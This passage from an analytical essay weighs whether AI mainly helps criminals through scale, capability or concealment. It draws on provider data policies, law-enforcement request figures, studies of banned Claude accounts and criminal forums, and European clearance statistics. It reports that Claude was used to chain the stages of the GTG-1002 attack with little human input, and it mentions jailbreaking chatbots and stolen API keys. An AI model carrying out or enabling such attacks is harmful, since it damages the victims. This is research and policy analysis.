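Some of this imbalance would remain even if people looked equally hard for the three uplifts. A company under attack can see that the attacker is fast, because requests arrive several times a second. An AI company can count what its users asked for, as Anthropic did in a study of accounts it had banned. Successful concealment shows up only as an unsolved case, and cases go unsolved for many other reasons, such as the victim never going to the police.

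### Does scale depend on concealment?

Someone who accepts everything the NCSC says about scale can still argue that concealment is the main help, because the risk of being caught builds up with every offence. Sending a thousand letters instead of one is worthwhile only if each letter remains hard to trace.

There is some evidence that working at scale exposes attackers. Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 because its activity was sustained. The NCSC also says the new attack systems are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though Martin reports that the NCSC warns future versions may put more emphasis on stealth.

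In both cases, however, the attacks became easier to detect. An organisation can notice and block a noisy attack without learning who was behind it. Anthropic did attribute the campaign to a state-sponsored group, but the response it describes consists of banning accounts, warning the affected organisations and sharing information with the authorities, and it doesn't mention anyone going on trial. If an attacker loses only an account when he is noticed, and can easily try again, he can keep attacking even if he is noticed often.

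The objection is right that large-scale crime is profitable only when the risk per offence is low, but AI isn't necessarily what keeps the risk low. A fraudster who writes to pensioners in another country already faced little risk because he was across a border, so AI mostly helps him by increasing the scale of his fraud.

The objection is stronger when the offender lives in the same country as his victims. If he has all the money paid into one account, a single complaint could expose all his frauds. He needs more false identities as his business grows, and AI can help make them. Without that help he might have to stay small, so it would be artificial to credit the extra income to scale alone.

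One system can also provide both kinds of help, letting attackers work faster and draw less attention. SiliconANGLE reports that in the campaign Google described, the software that stole the login details also sent its traffic out through the victim's own network, where it looked legitimate.

Scale can also protect offenders without making them harder to trace. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service says that it and the police have limited capacity, so they have to choose which cases to pursue. Suppose a police force can investigate 1,000 frauds a year. If AI doubles the number of reported frauds from 10,000 to 20,000, the share it can investigate falls from 10% to 5%. Each fraud is then half as likely to lead to an arrest, even if it leaves evidence as good as before.

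A fraudster is protected mostly by the volume of other people's crimes, since his own extra letters add little to the total. This protection is weaker if investigators can link a thousand letters to the same gang and treat them as one case. Where they can't, arrest rates would fall just as they would if AI had made offenders harder to trace, but the remedy would be more investigators rather than better tracing methods.

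## The case that using AI leaves more evidence: provider records

A fraudster who writes his own letter to pensioners leaves a copy with each victim and perhaps another on his laptop. If he asks ChatGPT to write it, OpenAI, which runs the chatbot, may also hold a copy, along with his email address and the card details for his subscription. He may also have asked the chatbot how to move money between countries, and a record of that question would help show his intent.

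On this view, AI makes criminals easier to trace because part of the crime now happens on the computers of a company that keeps records and obeys court orders. For example, Anthropic could measure how long Claude and its operators each worked during the GTG-1002 attacks. Human hackers working without AI would not have left a log like that with an outside company.

These records increase the risk of arrest only if the offender uses a service that keeps them and the police know what to ask for and can link the account to a real person.

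### What the company holds and how police get it

OpenAI's (2026) policy for police and other government agencies divides user data into two kinds, and US authorities need different legal documents for each.

| Data | Examples | What US authorities need |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content | Name, email address, payment details, transaction history | A subpoena, court order or search warrant |
| Content | Prompts, replies, files that the user uploads or the model produces | A search warrant or its equivalent |

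A user's conversations are harder to get from OpenAI than the name on the account. Investigators can often subpoena the name without going to a judge, but to get the conversations they need a warrant, which means convincing a judge that they have probable cause. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, OpenAI may hand over data without a subpoena, warrant or other legal order.

The distinction comes from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies surveillance law at Stanford, thinks it covers chatbots. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, she points out that courts have for more than 20 years treated data passing between a browser and a website as an "electronic communication", even though there is only a computer at the other end. Prompts and replies would then be the contents of a communication, and investigators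 would need a warrant to obtain them.

OpenAI's examples leave out users' IP addresses and tool calls (the commands a model issues when it works as an agent), both of which matter in cybercrime. US law generally treats IP addresses as non-content. Tool calls probably count as content, since the model produces them. They could show exactly what an attacker did, but the victim's investigators have to work out which company to ask, and the agent may carry no identifier to help them.

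The records also have to exist when the police ask for them. OpenAI will preserve an account's data for 90 days on request, and for another 90 if the police ask again, but warns that it may not otherwise keep the data. It has kept some conversations much longer. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised chat logs to newspapers suing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), a law firm's note on the dispute, dates those logs from December 2022 to November 2024, so the oldest were almost three years old at the time of the order. A detective who asks for a suspect's chats a year after a fraud might therefore find that OpenAI still has all of them, or that it has deleted them.

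Police wait longer for records when the provider is in another country. An Irish company provides ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and police from other countries usually have to approach it through government channels. A Dutch detective investigating a Dutch fraudster may therefore need help from Ireland to read the fraudster's chats.

The EU's AI Act also requires logging, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. These systems must record events automatically to help monitor how they perform, and the companies that supply and use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An ordinary chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system because a criminal uses it to write letters, so the requirement covers few of the services that a fraudster would want.

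### How often police ask

Every six months, OpenAI publishes the number of government requests it has received. The figures below come from its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 and from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
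| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose about elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794. It is still tiny compared with ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025. In the second half of that year, OpenAI disclosed data on at most 392 accounts, or about one for every two million weekly users. These figures exclude US national security requests, which OpenAI can report only as a range (here, 0 to 249).

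Anthropic's numbers are lower still. It received one request in the second half of 2024, for which it provided no data, and none in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, it received two requests for content and 20 for other data, covering at most 63 accounts, and provided some data in nine cases.

Anthropic bans far more users than the police ask about. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Most of these users were probably not criminals, since the company also bans people for breaches such as using Claude from a country where it isn't available. But if only one ban in a thousand involved a crime, that would still be 11,400 accounts.

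The number of requests may be small because police don't realise that a suspect used a chatbot, or because they find the same conversations on his phone. The published figures don't distinguish fraud from other crimes or show whether the data identified anyone, but they do show that provider records have so far played a part in very few investigations. The number of requests is likely to keep growing. In Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), Diggs, a former US attorney in Texas, predicts many more warrants for chatbot data.

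Child sexual abuse material is an exception, because US law requires companies to report what they find. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Several reports can concern the same user, and each may include information about that user. The center passes reports on to the police. In these cases, the company notices the offence before the police have a suspect, so its records are investigative traces.

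It would be hard to do the same for fraud. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent in that period, 12,614 came from software that compares uploads with images already known to show abuse. A similar list couldn't identify a scammer who asks for a polite letter from a bank, because an honest bank employee might ask for the same letter.

### A warrant that started from prompts

The first known US warrant for ChatGPT prompts became public in October 2025, when Forbes reported on it in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025). The case is U.S. v. Hoehner, in the federal court in Maine. US Homeland Security investigators had been trying since 2019 to identify the person behind at least 15 sites on the dark web, which hides its users' addresses. The sites carried child sexual abuse material and had at least 300,000 users.

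While talking to an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the replies. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from Star Trek. Another had produced part of a comic poem in the style of Donald Trump. Neither was related to the crimes, but together they were distinctive enough for investigators to ask OpenAI whose account they came from, and OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet.

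Press reports conflict on whether the spreadsheet identified the suspect. The headline of heise online's *Precedent* credits the ChatGPT data, but the article says investigators didn't depend on that data. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that the government never asked for identifying details because it believed it already knew who he was.

Gizmodo seems to be wrong about the request. Pfefferkorn writes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that the government did want to identify the administrator, and that the warrant covered names, addresses, payment data and other conversations. But the criminal complaint, which Gizmodo quotes, supports the view that the suspect's own conversations with the agent revealed his identity. He had described places where he had lived, his work on a military base and his hope of joining the military,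 for which he was too heavy. Military recruiters then told investigators about an applicant who had been over the weight limit in the summer of 2025 and had since lost weight. The spreadsheet's contents are not public. They may have confirmed his name, but the complaint doesn't rely on them.

The case is therefore poor evidence that provider records catch people who would otherwise escape. It does show that police can start with a prompt and ask whose it was. More often they start with a named account. For example, the FBI obtained a warrant for a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn notes that the FBI already knew who he was and could specify the account, so the prompts could only help test the case against him.

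Starting from the text could be especially useful in fraud, because the victim often still has it. If a chatbot wrote the letter to the pensioner and the fraudster sent it unchanged, the company may have an identical reply stored under his account. Police could then trace the letter to the account without already having a suspect. Pfefferkorn asks how well OpenAI can search for a reply by its text, and how far back. OpenAI's policy also requires a request to identify the account "unambiguously", and it isn't clear how the company would treat a text that matched several accounts.

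In Hoehner, a false match was very unlikely because the warrant described a specific prompt and long replies. A more ordinary request would match far too many people. Suppose one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users asks it to write a letter from a bank about a suspicious payment. A warrant for everyone who did so in a given week would return 8,000 accounts, almost all belonging to innocent people.

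Police have already used warrants like this to ask Google for the location data of every phone near a crime scene. One such *geofence warrant* led them to a bank robber, Okello Chatrie. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in his case that the Constitution's privacy protections cover phone location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the court left open whether the warrant had been specific enough. The ruling strengthens the argument that police need a warrant to read someone's chats, but it doesn't settle whether police can make a company search everybody's chats to find one person.

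Companies can also limit which records they are able to hand over. Pfefferkorn recounts that geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them. An AI company could make a similar change to how it stores prompts.

### Offenders whom the records miss

An offender can avoid the AI company by running an open-weight model on his own computer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who releases such a model permanently loses the ability to monitor its use or ban users.

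The drawback is that open models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones, whose weights companies keep to themselves. According to *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, the leading open model in October 2026 was as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In July AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened.

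A criminal needs only a model that is good enough for his crime, so the lag between closed and open models is a temporary disadvantage. Once a closed model can do a job, an open one will be able to do it about six months later, and anyone who has downloaded it can keep it for good. Open models have been able to write a clear, polite letter for years. If only the best closed models of December 2026 can carry out a certain attack, and the gap stays the same, an open model could do it by the summer of 2027. A model that runs on an ordinary computer might take until the end of that year, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading ones within a year.

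Current open models can already do serious damage. In late October, Epoch AI reported that one of them had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Open models may take longer to become capable of the hardest attacks. AISI cautions that its July result doesn't predict whether they will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

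Running a model at home still leaves evidence on the offender's own computer, but police can find it only if they already have a reason to search the computer. If he rents a more powerful machine, the company that owns it may have records of his payments. Some capable attackers also accept the risk of using a closed model, as GTG-1002 did with Claude.

An offender can also use somebody else's account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unknown people in a network that it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), they used stolen customer keys to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and made thousands of harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. Microsoft requires customers to give an accurate name, location and contact details, but a stolen key is linked to the details of the customer it was stolen from.

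By February 2025 Microsoft had nevertheless named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, all of whom it accused of supplying the service. It knew much less about those who had bought access. Of the seven users in the complaint, it had only an alias for four and only a country for the other three.

The complaint attributes the names to "investigation and discovery" without saying which evidence led to whom. Accomplices who talked probably helped. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how, after a court let the company seize the network's website, members speculated online about each other's identities and wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. A criminal who buys stolen access hides his identity from the AI company, but the seller may inform on him. Microsoft said at the time that it was preparing to refer the case to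 prosecutors. Its later *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes the seizure of domains in this case but no arrests, although it mentions arrests in other cases.

An account opened with false details can hide who its user is, even if it wasn't stolen. The same summary covers Storm-1152, a business in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, partly using AI, and sold them to other criminals. These were general Microsoft accounts rather than AI subscriptions, but they show how cheaply criminals can get an account in a false name. A company may have a record of everything such a user typed and still not know who he is, unless his payments or conversations reveal it.

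### What longer retention would cost

If provider records are useful but often missing, one answer is to make companies keep them for longer. An invented example shows how much that might achieve. Suppose that 60% of AI-using fraudsters use a service that keeps records, that the records still exist in 70% of those cases, that police know what to ask for in 20%, and that the account then leads to a real person half the time. The share of these fraudsters whom provider records identify is

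0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.2%

If longer retention meant the records still existed in 90% of cases, the share would rise to 5.4%. If police instead knew what to ask for twice as often, it would rise to 8.4%. The real figures might be quite different, but because there are so few requests, police probably have more to gain from knowing what to ask for than from longer retention.

A retention law could backfire if it led fraudsters to switch to open models. If a quarter of those who use logged services switched, the share using logged services would fall from 60% to 45%, and the share whom police identify would be about 4.1%, slightly lower than before the law.

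Meanwhile the company would hold more conversations from hundreds of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Many tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a friend. Parties to a lawsuit can also ask for these records, as the newspapers did. OpenAI objected that handing over the logs would harm its users' privacy, but the judge found that it hadn't explained how, given the court's restrictions on who could see them. OpenAI also has a procedure for lawyers in other civil cases who want a user's data (OpenAI, 2026).

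Pfefferkorn worries about warrants for prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status, and argues that governments will eventually request any data a company stores in readable form. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants AI companies to resist orders to search all their users' chats for leads. It argues that a valid warrant needs probable cause and a particular description of what the police are looking for, and that bulk orders often have neither.

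These objections are much weaker against a request to preserve one suspect's account, because it doesn't affect anyone else's conversations. US police can already make such a request before they have a warrant. But it works only if they find out about the account before the company deletes the records, and a pensioner who is embarrassed about being defrauded may not report it in time.

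## What offenders use AI for

Police see very few of the conversations that AI companies store, but the companies can study them. Anthropic has done so for 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking. Two teams of researchers have instead read what offenders write to one another about AI on underground forums. The simplest meaning of "mainly" is "most often", and these three studies are a good place to look for the most common use of AI. In them, much of the hiding was meant to avoid detection rather than to stop anyone tracing the activity to a person.

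### Accounts that Anthropic banned

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done with Claude and matched each action to a technique in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques run by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 goals.

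| What users got help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Only 54 of the 832 used Claude for *lateral movement*, or going from one computer to others after breaking in. Four in five used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so it isn't surprising that so many were writing software.

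Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Users also used Claude more often for work inside a victim's network. Searches for accounts to exploit there rose by 8.9%, while help with phishing fell by 8.6%.

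Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, concludes that AI can now do this work for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. The number of techniques users employed differed little by skill, averaging about 16 for the least skilled and about 20 for the most skilled.

This may be capability uplift, but the risk scores can't establish that. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also designed the score to flag worrying behaviour even without a known victim, so a high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded. Most of the techniques were familiar. The telecoms company Verizon analysed 11 months of the same data for its annual report on data breaches, and TechTarget reports that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques.

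### Hiding the code or hiding the hacker

In Guru and colleagues' data, 84.4% of the accounts used Claude to evade defences. When they coded the data, MITRE defined this category as the techniques that attackers use to "avoid detection throughout their compromise", such as removing security software or encrypting scripts. These techniques stop the victim's defences from noticing an attack, but they don't necessarily hide who the attacker is, so the figure doesn't show that AI helps hackers mainly by making them harder to trace.

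MITRE has since split the category into stealth and the impairment of defences, in the April 2026 edition of ATT&CK (*Updates*, 2026). The 84.4% figure combines the two. The new definition of stealth does not involve identity either. MITRE's *Stealth* describes attackers who hide their actions by making them look like normal behaviour.

Suppose a gang wants to encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom. If security software blocks the malware, the attack fails and the police may never hear about it. If AI disguises the malware well enough to get through, the attack succeeds, which is capability uplift. But the hospital finds out as soon as the demand arrives, and detectives start looking for the gang. Evading the hospital's defences may even make the gang's arrest more likely.

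When a spy never wants the victim to find out, disguising the intrusion also protects the spy, because nobody investigates an intrusion that nobody has noticed. Even if a company discovers a break-in a year later, the records that might have identified the intruder may be gone. Evading detection can therefore make offenders harder to trace, but how often it does depends on how many of them need the crime to stay secret. Guru and colleagues didn't sort the accounts by whether the offender needed secrecy.

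Much of the activity counted in the 84.4% doesn't hide the hacker, but some comes close. TechTarget mentions that attackers used AI for forensic clean-up, or removing traces of an attack, which can destroy evidence of who was responsible. The figure also leaves out some activity that may hide the hacker. Under malware development, for example, Guru and colleagues include software that stops websites from recognising a returning browser, which can make it harder to link several accounts to one user.

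How often offenders use AI for something is also a poor measure of how much it helps them. Evading defences was about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts. The riskiest users stood out for using Claude inside victims' networks and, in the case of GTG-1002, for getting it to link the stages of an attack with little human input. However, Anthropic built the risk score to identify dangerous attacks, so it may miss users whom AI helped mainly by keeping them anonymous.

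The study's sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. A hacker who worries about being traced has good reason to avoid Claude, or to reveal as little as possible when using it, so the study probably under-represents the offenders who care most about concealment. It also covers only accounts banned for hacking, so it is a poor guide to how other offenders, such as fraudsters who write to pensioners, use AI.

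### What offenders tell each other

Posts on underground forums can come from people whom no AI company has caught. Hughes and colleagues searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of these posts for terms such as "GPT" and "vibe coding" (getting AI to write software from a plain description). They found 808,526 discussion threads and kept the 97,895 that began in or after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The data run to 10 December 2025.

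Software sorted these threads into 122 topics, and Hughes and colleagues studied the 11 that concerned AI. Two researchers then coded 3,203 threads by hand. They had picked 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and had used a language model to find the other 2,603, which seemed to discuss AI-assisted coding or hacking.

The threads the language model chose were longer and looked more relevant than those in the random sample, but they made AI coding seem far more important. The most common criminal uses in the random sample were less dramatic: get-rich-quick schemes, websites full of generated text to earn advertising money, and petty fraud. Many of these schemes earn very little per attempt, so they were already automated before chatbots existed.

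Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software weakness, or to make it harder to detect malware that controls a victim's computer. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's data, in which almost two-thirds of accounts used Claude to disguise files or code. Perhaps many people try this and few succeed, since Guru and colleagues counted what users worked on, not whether it got past anyone's defences. Those who succeed may also keep quiet about it.

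AI did help offenders hide their use of automation. The University of Edinburgh, where Collier works, says AI was most successful at hiding patterns that defenders look for and at running social media bots. A thousand accounts posting the same message are easy to spot and ban. If a language model words each message differently, the accounts look more like separate people.

This mainly prevents detection, but it can also interfere with attribution by removing the shared wording that might link the accounts to one group.

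Sellers thought there was some demand for anonymity. In early 2023 one forum user advertised a chatbot with no safety rules and promised that customers could break the law without being traced. Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether such products worked. People mostly asked for free access or complained that the code was useless. In 2024 the self-described developers of another such chatbot admitted that it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions.

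Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read a further sample of 575 threads. By then, forum users had widely adopted Claude for coding, although beginners still complained that they couldn't get it to produce anything useful. Forum users also talked more about evading the device checks that companies use to stop people from opening many accounts. Again, these users were hiding the connection between accounts, mostly to avoid being banned.

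The study found no major disruption up to the middle of 2026, but it doesn't cover the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September. Its data also comes from forums anyone can join, and professional gangs may be using AI quite differently in private.

### Fear of being traced through AI

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) used a search tool from the security company Flare Systems to find discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. The study included some forums that admit only invited or vetted members. The tool returned 12,707 threads. After reviewing summaries of them, they kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They coded these by hand and grouped the codes into six themes.

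| Theme | Share of coded material |
|---|---|
| Misusing legitimate AI products | 24.4% |
| The market for criminal AI tools | 22.8% |
| Concerns about AI | 17.6% |
| New criminal uses of AI | 15.2% |
| Curiosity | 12.0% |
| Learning | 8.0% |

The largest topic was the quality of criminal AI products, at 16.4%, followed by new criminal uses and by ways of getting ordinary chatbots to ignore their safety rules, at 12.8%. Fears for *operational security*, the precautions offenders take to avoid exposure, made up 3.2%. All the published percentages are multiples of 0.4, which suggests about 250 coded items, of which only about eight concerned operational security.

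The 3.2% measures how often offenders worried that AI would expose them, not the share who use AI to hide. If anything, it supports the view that using AI leaves more evidence. The experienced users who raised the subject agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic actively help the police. One advised others to treat every new chat as if they were sitting in an investigator's office. Criminal AI services didn't seem safe either, because the police might be running them as traps, or the seller might have built in a way to steal from customers.

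Some offenders preferred models they could run on their own computers, partly for privacy and partly because these models refused fewer requests. Others replied that such models were far too weak for serious work, which is less true now that open models have improved.

Offenders' fear that AI would expose them may have been greater than the danger, since police rarely ask AI companies for data. But a false belief can still keep offenders away from AI or make them waste time disguising their questions. Dupont and colleagues suggest planting stories on the forums about criminals whom AI exposed. If police did that, the forums would be less reliable evidence of how risky AI is.

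The threads are an imperfect source. Dupont and colleagues warn that some contributors may be security analysts posing as criminals, and that real offenders keep valuable knowledge to themselves. Someone who had found a reliable way to stay anonymous with AI would have little reason to publish it. The study also leaves out threads about making pornography or intimate images without consent. That was reasonable for a study of how AI spreads among cybercriminals, but the case that AI helps offenders mainly by making them harder to trace is strongest for image-based abuse.

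### The most common use

In all three studies, offenders mostly used AI to produce things they could already make or buy, such as malware, scripts, spam and fake websites. This suggests that scale uplift is the most common kind of help, although some offenders may not have been able to make these things alone. Using AI to hide the crime from software is also very common. In Anthropic's data, more accounts used Claude for this than for writing malware, but they probably did much of it to make their attacks succeed.

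None of the studies found that offenders often used AI to hide their identities. This is weak evidence that they don't, because none of the studies had a separate category for that use. The two forum studies also cover some of the same months and perhaps some of the same forums, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

### Separating the act from the actor

Anthropic could learn more from the accounts it has already studied by recording separately which users tried to hide code from security software and which tried to hide their identity from investigators. The 84.4% corresponds to about 702 accounts. The published figures are compatible with 50 of those users also having tried to hide who they were, or with 500. Fifty would be 6% of the whole sample, about as many as used Claude for lateral movement, while 500 would be 60%.

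Even this would miss concealment that offenders didn't ask for, such as when the pensioner fraudster's polished English happens to hide his first language. Researchers would therefore have to compare the traces an offence left with those it would probably have left without AI.

Researchers would also need to know how the investigation ended. An AI company can see that a user asked for help hiding, but not whether the help worked. To find out, researchers would have to follow cases through to the police and record whether investigators identified the tool, the account, the group or the person, then compare the results with those for similar offences committed without AI.

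The hardest part would be finding a fair sample. Company records leave out offenders who run models at home, and seized computers mostly belong to people the police have already identified, so the offenders AI made hardest to trace would be missing from both. Victims' reports would include unsolved cases, but in many of those, investigators wouldn't know whether the offender had used AI.

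## How often offenders are caught, and what gives them away

How much concealment helps an offender depends on how likely the police were to catch them without it. Police statistics don't show which offenders used AI, but they include unsolved cases, so they give a rough idea of the risk of being caught.

### Clearance and charging rates

In 2025 German police cleared 31.4% of the 126,034 cybercrimes they recorded as domestic, but only 2.0% of another 207,888 committed from abroad or from an unknown location. A case counts as cleared when police know the legal identity of at least one suspect, even if the suspect is never convicted. The figures come from *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime 2025*, an annual report by Germany's federal criminal police (BKA). They cover attacks on computers and data, including computer fraud using other people's details, but not all online fraud.

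The gap between the two rates comes partly from how the police sort cases. They count a case as domestic if they find the offender in Germany, and as foreign if they don't know where he is. The BKA says the offender's location is unknown in the great majority of its foreign cybercrime cases. Many unsolved crimes by people living in Germany probably end up in the foreign group, which raises the domestic rate and lowers the foreign one. Across both groups, the police identified a suspect in about 13% of cases.

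Offenders are still harder to catch across borders. The clearance rate for foreign cases was 2.2% in 2024. Heise's *Crime statistics* reports that the BKA's president, Holger Münch, blamed the difficulty of investigating abroad and of getting help from the offenders' home countries. The BKA adds that legal obstacles can stop detectives from identifying an offender even when they have a promising lead. An offender can therefore stay unidentified without hiding very well.

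In Bavaria, at least, most of the money is lost to foreign offences. *Pressekonferenz zur Polizeilichen Kriminalstatistik in Bayern für 2025* (Herrmann, 2026), the state interior minister's speech on the annual figures, puts losses at €55.9 million from domestic internet crime and €409.7 million from foreign offences of all kinds, three-quarters of which involved the internet. Bavarian police cleared 60.2% of the domestic internet crimes but only 4.8% of the foreign offences. The 60.2% covers a much wider range of crimes than the national figure of 31.4%, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

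Austrian police cleared 30.8% of internet crimes in 2025, according to the federal criminal police's *Cybercrimereport 2025* (Bundeskriminalamt, 2026). They cleared 87% of dangerous threats made online, but only 28% of internet frauds, 16% of cases of illegal access to a computer system, and 9.6% of online extortion. People who receive a threat probably often know who sent it, while an extortionist can write to thousands of strangers.

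The rates for England and Wales are far lower, mainly because they count charges. In the year to March 2025, police charged or summonsed someone for 5,530 frauds and 61 computer misuse offences, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. These are the latest figures in the series because *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out fraud while the police move to a new reporting system. For comparison, it shows that 7.3% of other crimes with a victim led to a charge. The rate for robberies was 10.5%.

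| Place and period | Offences | Number recorded | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2025 | Domestic cybercrime | 126,034 | 31.4% | Police know who a suspect is |
| Germany, 2025 | Cybercrime from abroad or an unknown place | 207,888 | 2.0% | Police know who a suspect is |
| Austria, 2025 | All internet crime | 63,459 | 30.8% | Cases cleared by police |
| Austria, 2025 | Internet fraud | 31,001 | 28.1% | Cases cleared by police |
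| England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Fraud | 1,225,778 | 0.45% | Charges and summonses |
| England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Computer misuse | 55,576 | 0.11% | Charges and summonses |

The Austrian and English figures in this table measure different things, so they don't show that Austrian police are 60 times better at solving fraud. A clearance rate mostly measures how often police attribute an offence to a person. A charging rate also depends on whether they can reach that person and have enough evidence. The English charges also include offences from earlier years, because the Home Office can't yet match individual frauds to their outcomes.

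Even within England and Wales, the charging rate depends on which frauds one counts. *Fraud in the Digital Age* (2026) comes from the Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, a government-commissioned review led by the barrister Jonathan Fisher. According to an opinion article in the Law Gazette, it found that only one in a hundred reported frauds leads to a criminal justice outcome. Two industry bodies reported three-quarters of the Home Office's 1.2 million frauds. If we count only the 299,046 recorded by the national reporting centre, the 5,530 charges give a rate of at most 1.8%. The article also cites an estimate of 4.1 million frauds in the year to June 2025, reported or not, which is about 740 for every charge.

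### Where investigations fail

The English figures also show why investigations end without a charge. In the year to March 2025, police closed 42,847 fraud cases. In 43% of them, police had identified a suspect but lacked evidence or the victim's support, and in 34% they had no suspect. For computer misuse, by contrast, police had no suspect in 76% of the cases they closed, and had one but couldn't proceed in 20%.

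When a fraud reaches a detective, proving the case is a more common obstacle than finding a suspect. For hacking, finding a suspect is the main problem, so AI's help with concealment could matter more there. But the frauds that reach detectives are the ones with the best prospects, because a national bureau reviews the reports first and refers a fraud to a police force only if there is a viable lead. The number of offences it referred that year equalled about 4% of those recorded, and most frauds that left nothing to follow up never reached a detective.

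The Home Office gives several reasons why police solve so few frauds. Gangs often work from overseas, and online fraud leaves little tangible evidence, such as security footage. Cases take a long time to reach court, and some agencies that investigate fraud don't report their results. Offenders could benefit from all of this before AI.

The number of frauds the bureau referred doubled, from 24,870 to 50,715. One might expect fewer referrals if AI were removing leads, but the bureau had also changed how it chose cases, and one very large case, sent to London's Metropolitan Police, accounted for almost nine-tenths of the increase. Changes of that size could easily hide an effect of AI.

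### Looking for AI in the trend

Austria's clearance figures are the most useful because they start well before ChatGPT. Police there cleared 38.7% of internet crimes in 2016, 33.9% in 2022 and 30.8% in 2025. About 60% of the fall had happened by the end of 2022, only a month after ChatGPT's release.

Much of the earlier fall could be because detectives couldn't keep up with the growing number of offences. Between 2016 and 2022, recorded offences rose 4.6-fold and solved ones fourfold. Since 2022, recorded offences have risen by only 5%, while the number solved has fallen by 4%. Growth in crime explains this later fall less easily, and AI may have made some offenders harder to identify. The Bundeskriminalamt gives another explanation, which is that criminal groups increasingly divide up the work and cooperate with one another, making them harder to prosecute.

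Austria's clearance rates moved in different directions between 2024 and 2025, so they don't settle whether AI makes offenders harder to catch. The rate for internet fraud fell from 30.8% to 28.1%. The Bundeskriminalamt says fraudsters continued to turn to deepfakes and automation in 2025, so AI could have contributed. But the rate for online extortion rose from 7.8% to 9.6%, and the rate for illegal access to computer systems rose from 12.6% to 15.7%, even though hackers have also been using AI. Police solved only 74 more hacking cases than the year before, however, and a few large investigations could account for the increase.

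In Germany the domestic rate barely changed between 2024 and 2025, and the foreign rate fell from 2.2% to 2.0%. The BKA says police have no figures on the use of AI in cybercrime, so nobody can compare the clearance rates of crimes committed with and without it. Its chapter on AI describes attacks that are easier, faster and more convincing. It mentions that AI may help attackers go unnoticed for longer, but not that it makes them harder to identify.

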